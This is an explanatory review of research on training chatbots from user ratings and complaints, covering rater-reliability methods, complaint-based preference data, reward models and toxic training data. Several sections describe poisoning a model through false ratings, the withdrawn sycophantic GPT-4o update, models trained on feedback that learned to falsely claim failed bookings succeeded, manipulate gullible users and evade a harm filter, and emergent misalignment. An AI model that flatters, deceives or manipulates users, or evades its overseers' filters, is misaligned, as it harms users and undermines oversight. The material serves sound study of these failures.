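To test the scoring method, Ju and colleagues had three reviewers label each of 527 messages from 81 conversations. An existing safety classifier supplied the trust scores. Considering the user's other messages identified poor messages more accurately than judging each message alone. The test was small, and it couldn't measure how well the method finds false user ratings because the messages had none.

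Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, examined the ratings themselves. They analysed 227,637 BlenderBot 3 conversations from August to November 2022 and classed a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. This applied to 26% of the conversations. Three paid reviewers then judged a sample of the chatbot's answers without relying on the users' ratings:

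| User's reaction to the answer | Reviewers judged it good: standard conversations | Reviewers judged it good: adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Liked | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Disliked as off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Disliked as inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Disliked as nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Disliked for another reason | 71.1% | 65.9% |

Reviewers approved of nearly half of the answers that users had disliked, when the results are weighted by how often users gave each reason for a dislike. Some of those dislikes were presumably mistakes or sabotage, but others reflect ordinary disagreement about what makes a good reply.

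Hostile users' complaints were about as reliable as other users'. When hostile users called an answer off topic or nonsensical, reviewers agreed slightly more often than with other users, partly because the chatbot gave worse answers in those conversations. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback in adversarial conversations is genuine. A developer who discards every rating from a rude user would lose many valid complaints, so it makes more sense to judge users' reliability by their ratings than by their language.

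User-level filtering helped only slightly with these real ratings. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on users' likes and dislikes, and it predicted the reviewers' verdicts with 80.7% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 82.0% after they removed the ratings of users who disagreed too often with a cross-checking model. A reward model trained on about a quarter as many labels from paid reviewers reached 88.8%, and combining those labels with the filtered user ratings gave 89.2%. The paid labels improved accuracy far more than the filter did, though the comparison favours them because reviewers of the same kind also supplied the answers for the test.

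### Learning which raters to trust

When several people rate the same message, a developer can estimate each rater's reliability from how much their ratings agree, without training a language model. In *Learning to love diligent trolls*, Ilagan (2023) borrowed the idea from automated essay scoring, where developers have to allow for strict and lenient graders.

Ilagan's method, latent class analysis, assumes that every message belongs to one of two hidden groups. Each user has one probability of marking a message "safe" if it is in the first group and another if it is in the second. Without reading the messages, an algorithm estimates these probabilities from the ratings that different users gave the same messages, then assigns each message to the group that best explains its ratings.

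Ilagan simulated 50 users, had five of them rate each of 200 messages, and compared the method with a majority vote. When 90% of the users were trolls who reversed 95% of their labels, the method inferred the correct labels with high accuracy, while the majority vote produced the trolls' labels. When the same share of users labelled mostly at random, the method was highly inaccurate and sometimes did worse than the vote.

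Labels from consistent liars are useful because a developer can reverse them. If someone is wrong 95% of the time, their reversed labels are right 95% of the time. Someone who labels at random is right half the time, and reversing those labels doesn't make them more accurate.

The ratings can't show which of the two groups is the safe one, so Ilagan assumed it was the larger group, because a decent chatbot should give safe answers more than half the time. Ilagan did not directly compare the method with the filters that Ju and colleagues had tested. Using the method would also require showing users' private conversations to other users, which Ilagan acknowledges is a privacy problem.

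More recent methods estimate the raters' reliability and the quality of the answers together. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give each rater s a reliability β between −1 and 1, and each answer a quality score r. The probability that the rater prefers answer A to answer B is:

$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\sigma\big(\beta_s\,(r_A-r_B)\big)$$

Here σ again turns any number into a probability. If A is better than B by 2 points, an ideal rater (β = 1) chooses A 88% of the time, a random one (β = 0) 50%, and a saboteur (β = −1) 12%. The algorithm alternates between estimating the reliabilities and estimating the quality scores until both stop changing. It doesn't need questions with known answers, which many rating platforms use to test their workers.

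The formula has the same weakness as Ilagan's two groups. Changing the sign of every β and every r leaves the probabilities the same, so the ratings fit honest raters and liars equally well. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, resolve this by assuming that reliable raters outnumber saboteurs. When that was true, their method found the correct direction in about 99% of simulated settings. Each rater can judge different examples, so raters don't have to read each other's conversations. The method was tested on simulated robot control, not on chatbots.

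*RE-PO* (2025) applies a similar approach to language models. During training, it estimates how likely each label is to be correct and how reliable each rater is, and gives doubtful labels less weight.

*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) tested rater scores on a much larger scale, using data from Community Notes, where users of the social network X rate each other's fact-checking notes. It replaced the ratings of some of the 172,780 active raters with partisan, random or always favourable ones. With 1,000 of these simulated attackers, a randomly chosen honest rater scored higher than a randomly chosen attacker 96% of the time. The attackers acted independently, and a coordinated group would be harder to separate from honest raters.

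All of these methods could mistake an unusual opinion for sabotage. If a small group of users consistently prefers blunt answers and everyone else prefers gentle ones, the group may receive negative reliability scores, and the developer would then reverse its ratings. Ignoring those ratings is less risky than reversing them, unless there is other evidence of bad faith.

### Poisoning a model through its feedback buttons

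Feedback poisoning means giving false ratings to change what a model later tells other people. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one ordinary user could do this using only a chat window and the rating buttons. They simulated the attack on small models with about 7 billion parameters and mixed the false ratings with ordinary ones.

A few hundred false ratings were enough to change the model's answers. In one test, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were false ratings. The model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and in up to 65% afterwards. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only its overall ability would have missed the problem.

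The number of false ratings mattered more than their share. In a test with false financial news, Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 false ratings with 10,000 ordinary ones. After training, the model still chose the false claim 73% of the time, up from 34% before. A large volume of honest feedback may therefore protect less than developers expect.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. In most of these tests with false facts, the model went back to what it had said before training. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were false, it repeated the false claim in only 16% of its answers. Insecure programming habits were an exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended coding answers after just 200 false ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than teaching it a new fact.

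These experiments had no filters, and commercial developers may have defences that outsiders can't test. Filters that check individual examples might still miss a false rating, because if nobody else has rated the same claim, there is little to compare the rating with. Limiting how many ratings each account can contribute would address the problem more directly, since the effect depends on the number of false ratings. An attacker could get round the limit by using many accounts, and the developer would then have to link those accounts by looking for similar messages. The developer has to apply both limits and user-level filters before de-linking conversations from accounts.

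### Honest ratings that mislead

Ratings can distort a model even if every rater is honest. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) showed in *Feedback Gerrymandering* that whoever assigns items to raters can steer the result. If past ratings show that one person is strict about health advice and another about politics, an organiser who wants more "unsafe" labels can assign health advice to the first and politics to the second.

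Liu and colleagues simulated this with real judgements of chatbot safety from 104 people. Each person judged three items and each item had three judges, so the numbers looked balanced however the organiser assigned the items. The researchers trained a model on the judgements and had it assess new answers. The share it flagged as unsafe rose from 16% to 72% in one version of the experiment but only from 0% to 5% in another, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the items and the people.

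A developer chooses when to ask ordinary chatbot users for a rating and which ratings to keep, although nobody assigns those users to conversations. Tests of individual users would not reveal a skew from these choices, because no single user has done anything wrong. In a second experiment, with ratings of road hazards in videos, Liu and colleagues reduced the organiser's influence by fixing some assignments in advance with a rule that ignored people's earlier votes.

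## What can a model learn from an angry user?

A written complaint often explains why a user disliked an answer, which a thumbs-down doesn't record. Researchers use the term "implicit feedback" for evidence about an answer's quality in what the user writes next, such as a correction or a complaint. This evidence can still be useful when the user is angry. In the Searchable study, about half of hostile messages were reactions to a chatbot's mistakes, and a developer who deletes such a message loses the explanation of what went wrong.

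### From a complaint to a preference pair

Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot to summarise a study of reading for a letter to parents, in at most 150 words. The chatbot writes 400 words full of technical terms. The teacher replies, "Are you stupid? I said 150 words, and no parent knows what phonemic awareness is."

A developer can turn this exchange into a preference pair in three steps:

1. A language model extracts the complaint. The teacher wanted at most 150 words and no unexplained technical terms. "Are you stupid?" contains no instruction, so the model leaves it out.
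2. A language model rewrites the old answer to meet those two demands.
3. The developer marks the rewrite as better and the old answer as worse, with the teacher's original request as the prompt for both.

The pair leaves out the insult. It also leaves out the complaint, because the chatbot should learn to give the better answer before anyone complains.

The method can go wrong in two ways. If the teacher had first mentioned the word limit in the complaint, the pair would train the chatbot to write short summaries for people who never asked for them. If an angry user insists that a correct answer is wrong, a rewrite that satisfies the user will introduce an error.

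### Does the complaint improve the training data?

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi tested whether the content of a complaint adds anything useful. They looked for four kinds of negative feedback in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and explaining how to fix it, and asking for missing information. GPT-4o-mini then wrote new answers to the requests whose original answers had drawn such feedback. In one version, the prompt contained only the request. In the other, it also included the original answer and the complaint.

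The researchers trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate 20,000 of the new answers at a time. They tested the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions written by people, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which contains longer and harder requests from real users. The table shows scores after training on WildChat conversations. Higher scores are better, but the two tests use different scales.

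| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, new answers | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| Requests that drew complaints, new answers | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Same requests, answers rewritten to meet the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best results of any training data on the short questions but the worst on the hard ones. Vicuna did worse on WildBench than it had without extra training. One explanation Liu, Zhang and Choi offer is that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess unstated wishes may follow those instructions less closely.

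The complaints were also hard to find. In whole conversations that the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and only 61% of the messages it flagged contained any. So some of the "complaints" in the training data were probably ordinary messages.

Jin and colleagues got better results from complaints, partly because they filtered more heavily. They kept English conversations of at most ten turns and removed those that used a common template for writing image prompts. They dropped users with fewer than three conversations because that was too little history to reveal their preferences, and users with more than 100 because they were often running automated programs. They then used a language model to select the users who gave meaningful feedback.

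Their instructions for rewriting an answer also limited how much a complaint could change it. The rewriting model had to follow safety guidelines "even if the user suggests otherwise", and it could not make the answer much longer unless the user asked for it.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the resulting pairs, which came from 1,268 users. Another model then compared Llama's answers with ChatGPT's original answers in held-out conversations. Llama won 32.5% of the comparisons before training and 52.0% afterwards. It won 46.3% after training on rewrites produced without seeing the old answer or the complaint. Training on complaints improved results by only 2.5 percentage points when the rewrites were not filtered for quality, compared with 23.4 points when they were.

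The complaints mattered much less on two standard tests made up of separate questions. Compared with training on answers rewritten from scratch, training with the complaints raised the score from 34.7% to 35.2% on one test and from 50.0 to 51.2 on the other. This result is closer to what Liu, Zhang and Choi found. Complaints seem to teach a model more about continuing a conversation with a particular kind of user than about answering a difficult question with clear instructions.

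Jin and colleagues also replaced ChatGPT's answers in the logs with answers from Llama, to avoid training on ChatGPT's output. Users had therefore complained about answers that Llama had not written, and some of Llama's answers may not have had the same faults. The minimum of three conversations excludes anyone who tries a chatbot once, explains angrily what it got wrong and never returns.

A complaint can help even if it does not give the right answer. In a separate experiment, Jin and colleagues took 10,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems and simulated users who only pointed out the first faulty step, with comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Training on rewrites based on these comments raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%.

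### Which complaints are justified?

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, trained a reward model directly on users' reactions, without building preference pairs. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to sort follow-up messages from WildChat into five categories:

| Category | Example | Score for the previous answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "You didn't answer my question." | 1 |
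| Error correction | "I asked for Python, not C++." | 2 |
| Neutral or unclear | "Okay, next question." | None; left out of training |
| Positive engagement | "Great point! What about the dynamic case?" | 3 |
| Explicit satisfaction | "Perfect answer." | 4 |

Peng and colleagues sorted a first sample of 10,000 follow-ups into broader categories and found that 17% were negative, 1% were positive and the rest were neutral. Jin and colleagues classed about 36% of follow-ups in WildChat as new attempts with feedback. Their figure is higher largely because they included calm refinements of a request, whereas Peng and colleagues required clear criticism.

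The final collection contained about 186,000 scored answers. The reward model learned to estimate the probability that an answer's score, y, would exceed each level, and added these probabilities together:

$$R=1+P(y>1)+P(y>2)+P(y>3)$$

If the model gives an answer an 80% chance of scoring above 1, a 50% chance of scoring above 2 and a 10% chance of scoring above 3, the reward is 1 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 2.4.

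Some users complained because a chatbot had rightly refused a harmful request. Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b check the negative messages for such cases and corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the final collection. In tests where refusing was right, the smaller of their two reward models preferred the refusal to the other answer 90.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% when they trained it without the corrections.

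The corrections also made the reward model worse on harmless requests, where the share of pairs in which it scored the helpful answer higher fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. Evidently, a few hundred unjustified complaints can make a reward model score refusals too low, and correcting those labels can make it score refusals too high. Developers therefore have to test the model on both harmful and harmless requests after changing such labels.

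The categories could also make an answer's score depend on the user's temper. The labelling instructions place expressions of frustration under rejection and do not cover angry messages that also identify the error. "I asked for Python, not C++" gives the answer a 2, but the same sentence with an insult in front could give it a 1.

Even with these flaws, the reactions were useful for training. Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on them and used it to train Llama-3.1-8B, whose average score on six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6. Using ArmoRM instead, an existing reward model trained on preference data, raised the score to 60.4.

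### Turning complaints into rules

In *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) added a step between the complaint and the rewrite, in which a language model turns the user's feedback into short rules for answering the original request. Each rule has to describe what to do, not what to avoid. In one example, a chatbot had written a news report about a brain study, and the user asked it to mention an earlier study and explain the term ECoG. The model wrote a rule for each change and then rewrote the report to follow both.

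The system discards a conversation if the feedback yields no rules, so it would discard one where the user only calls the chatbot useless. If an insult came with a real complaint, the system would probably leave the insult out of the rule but keep it in the conversation.

Unexpected feedback is harder to judge, because a surprising rule may be something the model needs to learn or may be nonsense. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues group similar conversations and have the model predict the rules for each request without seeing the feedback. They then measure the distance between the predicted rules and the users' rules, which they call the cognitive gap.

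Their argument for trusting small gaps uses Bayes' theorem. Let α be the share of feedback that is useful, and let k be how many times more likely useful feedback is than noise to have a small gap. The share of noise among feedback with a small gap is then:

$$P(\text{noise}\mid\text{small gap})=\frac{1}{1+\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,k}$$

If half the feedback is useful and k is 9, only 10% of the feedback with a small gap is noise. Wang and colleagues assume that useful feedback and noise are about equally likely when the gap is large, so the share of noise there stays at 50%.

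For groups with a small gap, the system trains an add-on to the model on the preference pairs and keeps it only if its answers are better than the original model's in a test. For the other groups, and those whose add-on fails the test, the system trains a critic that predicts what users would object to in a draft. The original model then uses these predictions to revise its draft. This keeps the model from learning directly from bad feedback, but it takes longer.

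The table gives results for one model, Qwen3-8B, on four kinds of task. The middle column comes from training with Direct Preference Optimization on all the preference pairs, without sorting them into groups.

| Task | Original model | Trained on all pairs | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short request, long answer | 74.4 | 70.4 | 77.1 |
| Short request, short answer | 72.4 | 72.9 | 76.3 |
| Long request, long answer | 63.4 | 61.7 | 64.2 |
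| Long request, short answer | 46.9 | 47.1 | 50.0 |

Training on every pair made the model worse on two of the four tasks, even though a language model had already filtered the feedback. The same training lowered a second model, phi-4, on three of the four tasks, with one score falling from 46.5 to 32.6. The full system improved both models' scores on all four tasks.

The cognitive gap check mattered less than the theory suggests, and mainly saved computing time. Wang and colleagues found that leaving it out did not directly affect the quality of the final system, because the later test also caught the failures.

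These results come from simulated users, whose feedback may be tidier than that of angry people. The system also did best in a smaller test that used 1,200 real conversations for training. The reward model that Peng and colleagues had trained on user reactions scored the answers in that test, so the scores measured the answers' appeal to users more than their correctness.

### Are rude complaints as useful as polite ones?

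None of the four studies tests hostile complaints separately from polite ones. Liu, Zhang and Choi came closest, but they measured toxicity in the requests that came before the feedback. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users praised chatbots for answering requests they should have refused. Peng and colleagues grouped frustration with plain rejection. Jin and colleagues mention harmful feedback as a reason for filtering, and Wang and colleagues sorted feedback by its content, but neither group reports results by tone.

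The best available evidence is indirect. Hostile users' complaints about BlenderBot 3 were about as reliable as other users', but that does not show that training on the hostile users' complaints would improve a model as much.

Researchers could test this with public logs. They could label complaints as hostile or polite, match them by topic and type of error, build an equally large set of preference pairs from each group, and train the same model on each set. Matching would matter because people may swear more about some kinds of failure than others.

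### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Training a chatbot on complaints and ratings rewards it for pleasing users, even when that doesn't help them. This can make it sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters people when it should correct them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that was so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days.

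OpenAI started the release on 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

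The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI still considered these ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believed that the new reward and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and it said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and it published no experiment separating the effects of these changes, so the ratings were probably one cause among several.

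OpenAI's tests missed the problem for a related reason. The pre-release trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was unlikely to reveal that the model's answers had become too geared to winning users' approval. The small group of users in the trial appeared to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy and went ahead.

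In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the fault to too much focus on short-term feedback. It promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but did not promise to stop using ratings. In the longer account, it said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, allow problems with a model's behaviour to block a release even when user trials looked good, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release.

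### Models that learned whom to manipulate

A model trained on ratings can learn behavior worse than flattery, such as manipulation and deception. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B in rounds. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, other language models supplied the users' ratings, and the researchers trained it to produce more of what had rated high and less of what had rated low.

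The study tested four situations. In one, the chatbot had to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the error. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a harmful desire, such as returning to drug use, and gave good ratings when the chatbot supported it, so the chatbot learned to encourage them.

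Most people would not reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the second experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. These users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect also appeared when the descriptions did not directly call the users gullible.

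There is less opportunity for this kind of targeting with paid raters, because the model usually has no information about them. In an ordinary chat, the person who rates the answer also wrote the messages before it.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

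The second remedy was to use GPT-4o-mini before training to filter out conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. The researchers tried filtering with a general instruction, a longer list of principles, and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every case.

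In the booking experiment, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings. The chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel to New York in such weather. The filter missed this subtler tactic, which still avoided the bad rating. In the conversations about harmful desires, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model learned the behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

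A screen for hostile language would not have helped either, because the harmful conversations ended with satisfied users. These users sincerely liked the answers, so checking for deliberately false ratings would not have solved the problem.

The experiment shows what this kind of training can do, but not how often it happens in commercial chatbots. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated users sometimes behaved unrealistically. The ratings were also the main goal of training, whereas commercial developers usually combine several rewards. The researchers did find similar behaviour in a second model family, Google's Gemma 2, with up to 27 billion parameters.

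### How much do real people reward agreement?

Later studies of real ratings suggest that the danger is genuine but uneven. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined ratings of Claude in conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs-up than conversations in general. The share was still above average when the user's beliefs actually became distorted, but well below average when the distortion affected the user's value judgements or actions. Some users may have recognised the harm after acting on the advice, while users who believe something false have no obvious reason to complain.

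*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) measured whether people prefer agreeable answers in three public collections of comparisons. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled raters from five countries. In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable.

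Agreement is harmless when the user is right, so the researchers also separated the comparisons by whether the user's claim was valid. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the difference rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The preference for agreement therefore depends heavily on who rates the answers and what the developer asks them to judge.

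Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend collecting ratings from a more representative group of people and checking the data separately for valid and invalid claims before training. A developer who learns from complaints could likewise check whether the user was right before rewriting the answer to satisfy them.

Personalisation needs a separate check for inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question increased such agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. Jin and colleagues used similar profiles, drawn from each user's past conversations, to make their trained model's answers more personal. The profiles raised the model's win rate against ChatGPT from 52.0% to 54.9%, but the judge simulated how the user would rate the answers, so some of that gain could come from telling users what they wanted to hear.

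Sycophancy has also outlasted the GPT-4o episode. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used a language model to rate how much a chatbot flattered participants and agreed with their stated positions. Across 30 tasks, both ratings averaged above the neutral midpoint, even when the chatbot had no instructions to be more sycophantic. The ratings do not show whether this came from user feedback, other training data or the way people asked their questions.

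## Does removing hostile conversations make a model better?

Deleting hostile conversations also removes the corrections they contain, so it needs to bring some benefit. The main argument for deletion is that a model takes on the character of the text it trains on. Experiments confirm that training on a narrow set of bad examples can change a model's behaviour broadly, but in those experiments the bad text was in the assistant's answers. There is much less evidence that training on a user's insult harms a model when the chatbot answers it well.

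### How narrow bad training spreads

Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). Each answer was only code with a security flaw, without any comment or warning. They then asked the model eight unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave harmful answers 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned the same way, gave harmful answers about 50% of the time. Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in February 2025 and called it emergent misalignment.

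Flawed code alone did not cause the misbehavior. When the researchers kept the same code but had the user ask for insecure code, for example for teaching, the model did not start to misbehave in the same way. A model they had trained to comply with harmful requests did not either. They suggest that the important factor is the assistant's apparent intent. Developers should therefore be careful about editing the user's side of a log, because a filter that removed a user's request for flawed code but kept the code could turn a harmless example into a harmful one.

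In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much bad training data it takes to make a model misaligned. They trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of bad answers. The model became misaligned when 25% of the answers were subtly wrong health advice, but it took 75% when the bad answers were insecure code.

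Wang and colleagues found a much earlier warning sign inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many distinct patterns, and identified one they named the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, this pattern responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made GPT-4o give harmful answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in misaligned models. The pattern became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

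In the public logs that Zeng and colleagues audited, roughly one user message in 800 was openly hostile, far below 5%. The comparison is only a rough guide, because the 5% refers to bad answers and a developer may select logs in a way that raises the hostile share. Wang and colleagues also warn that 25% is not a safe limit, because much smaller amounts of deliberately poisoned data can change a model.

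In this case the damage was easy to reverse. After the model was trained on insecure code, further training on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Using 120 examples of correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5%. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers prioritize checking the data used at the end of training.

### Human-written abuse and machine-written answers

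In nearly all known cases of emergent misalignment from fine-tuning, a language model wrote the bad answers used for training. Human-written text seems to have a weaker effect. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written data, the models became broadly misaligned only if they also became slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned from the start.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared the two kinds of text directly. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated patterns like the toxic persona. The search turned up stories about villains, accounts of domination and sarcastic opinion posts. The researchers paired 1,000 of these documents with suitable user requests and trained models to give the documents as answers. In a second version, GPT-4o-mini used the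 documents only as inspiration and wrote new requests and answers. The table shows the results for one model, Gemma 3 27B, with the same training settings:

| Answers in the training data | Misaligned answers afterwards | Incoherent answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents, tidied up | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| New answers by GPT-4o-mini on the same material | 10.4% | 9.6% |

The subject matter contributed too. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the training answers from randomly chosen documents, only 4.0% of the trained model's answers were misaligned. Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether the machine-written answers did more harm because of their wording or because they fitted the question-and-answer format better.

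Putting the villains' words in the assistant's role was a harsher test than leaving an insult in a user's message. In a hostile chat log, the user wrote the abuse and a model wrote the answers. The answers therefore look more like the data that caused misalignment, which is a reason to check them before the user's language. This is an inference from related experiments, since neither research team trained on real hostile logs.

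### Predicting harm from a model's internal activity

A developer can estimate how a sample will affect a model before training on it. One method uses a persona vector, which is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, explains, software can build the vector from a plain description of the trait. The model writes some answers that show the trait and some that don't, and the vector is the difference between the average internal activity (h) in the two groups:

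$$v=\bar h_{\text{with trait}}-\bar h_{\text{without trait}}$$

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 study from Anthropic. The traits included sycophancy and "evil", which *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) defines as actively seeking to harm or manipulate people. Chen and colleagues used the vectors to predict which training samples, including some from real chat logs, would shift a model's character, and compared the results with filtering by a language-model judge. With the vectors, they found some samples that the judge had missed.

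*DataShield* (2026) uses a similar calculation to find risky samples in training data that looks harmless. The score measures how far an answer moves the model's activity along a chosen direction, starting from the end of the prompt:

$$\text{score}=\left(\bar h_{\text{answer}}-h_{\text{prompt}}\right)\cdot\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The direction in this case represents compliance. Fine-tuning two small models on the 1,000 samples with the highest scores made attacks on them succeed far more often, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 with the lowest scores kept them safe.

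The subtraction would be useful for hostile logs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user's threats leave a model's activity at 2.0 along the "evil" direction. A calm answer that averages 0.5 would score −1.5, while an answer that threatens the user back and averages 3.5 would score +1.5. A moderation classifier that read only the user's message would treat the two logs alike.

These methods require access to the model's internal activity and look only for traits chosen in advance. Checking the model after training cannot fully replace them, because the damage varies between questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could help predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards.

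### What toxic text does in pretraining

The case for keeping hostile material comes mostly from studies of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of general text. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different selections of text. To test toxicity filters, they used Perspective API, which scores text for profanity, insults and threats.

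Models trained on more heavily filtered data wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognising it. The strictest filter removed 39% of the training data and lowered average performance on question-answering tests by 2.7%. Removing the 8% of the data with the lowest toxicity scores instead raised performance on those tests by 1.7% and produced the models that were best at recognising toxic text. Some of the loss under the strictest filter may come from having less text to train on. Toxic documents also weren't necessarily low-quality, since books scored high for both toxicity and quality.

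Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether toxic text in pretraining makes a model easier to correct later. They pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic. One was steering, which pushes the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. The table shows toxicity scores on one test, from 0 to 100, where lower is better:

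| Correction after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Direct Preference Optimization | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model, but with any of the corrections it was less toxic. Strong steering made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the 4chan model, so weak steering is the fairer comparison. The 4chan model with weak steering was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and its general language ability suffered much less.

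Li and colleagues explain this by saying that when a model is trained on little toxic text, its internal direction for toxicity overlaps with the directions for other concepts, so suppressing toxicity disturbs those concepts too. More toxic examples make the direction more distinct. They found support for this in a tiny artificial model and in Olmo-1B, where simple classifiers detected toxicity from the model's internal activity more accurately when its training data included 4chan text.

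With steering, the model's toxicity was lowest when 10% of the training text was toxic, and it rose again beyond that. Adding toxic text improved the results of ordinary fine-tuning, the correction closest to training on good conversations, by less than two points.

Filtering pretraining data may also matter less after later stages of training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested removing text about AI, not toxic text. Once positive examples were added, filtering brought only marginal further gains, which shrank after later training. The researchers considered the benefit too small to justify the complexity and the risk of losing useful data.

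### Why these results may not apply to conversations

The 4chan experiment doesn't show that a tenth of a developer's chat logs should be abusive. Its models trained on more than 20 billion tokens and were corrected afterwards. A fine-tuning set, however, may contain only a few thousand conversations, and it comes late in training, when there is less opportunity to correct what the model learns.

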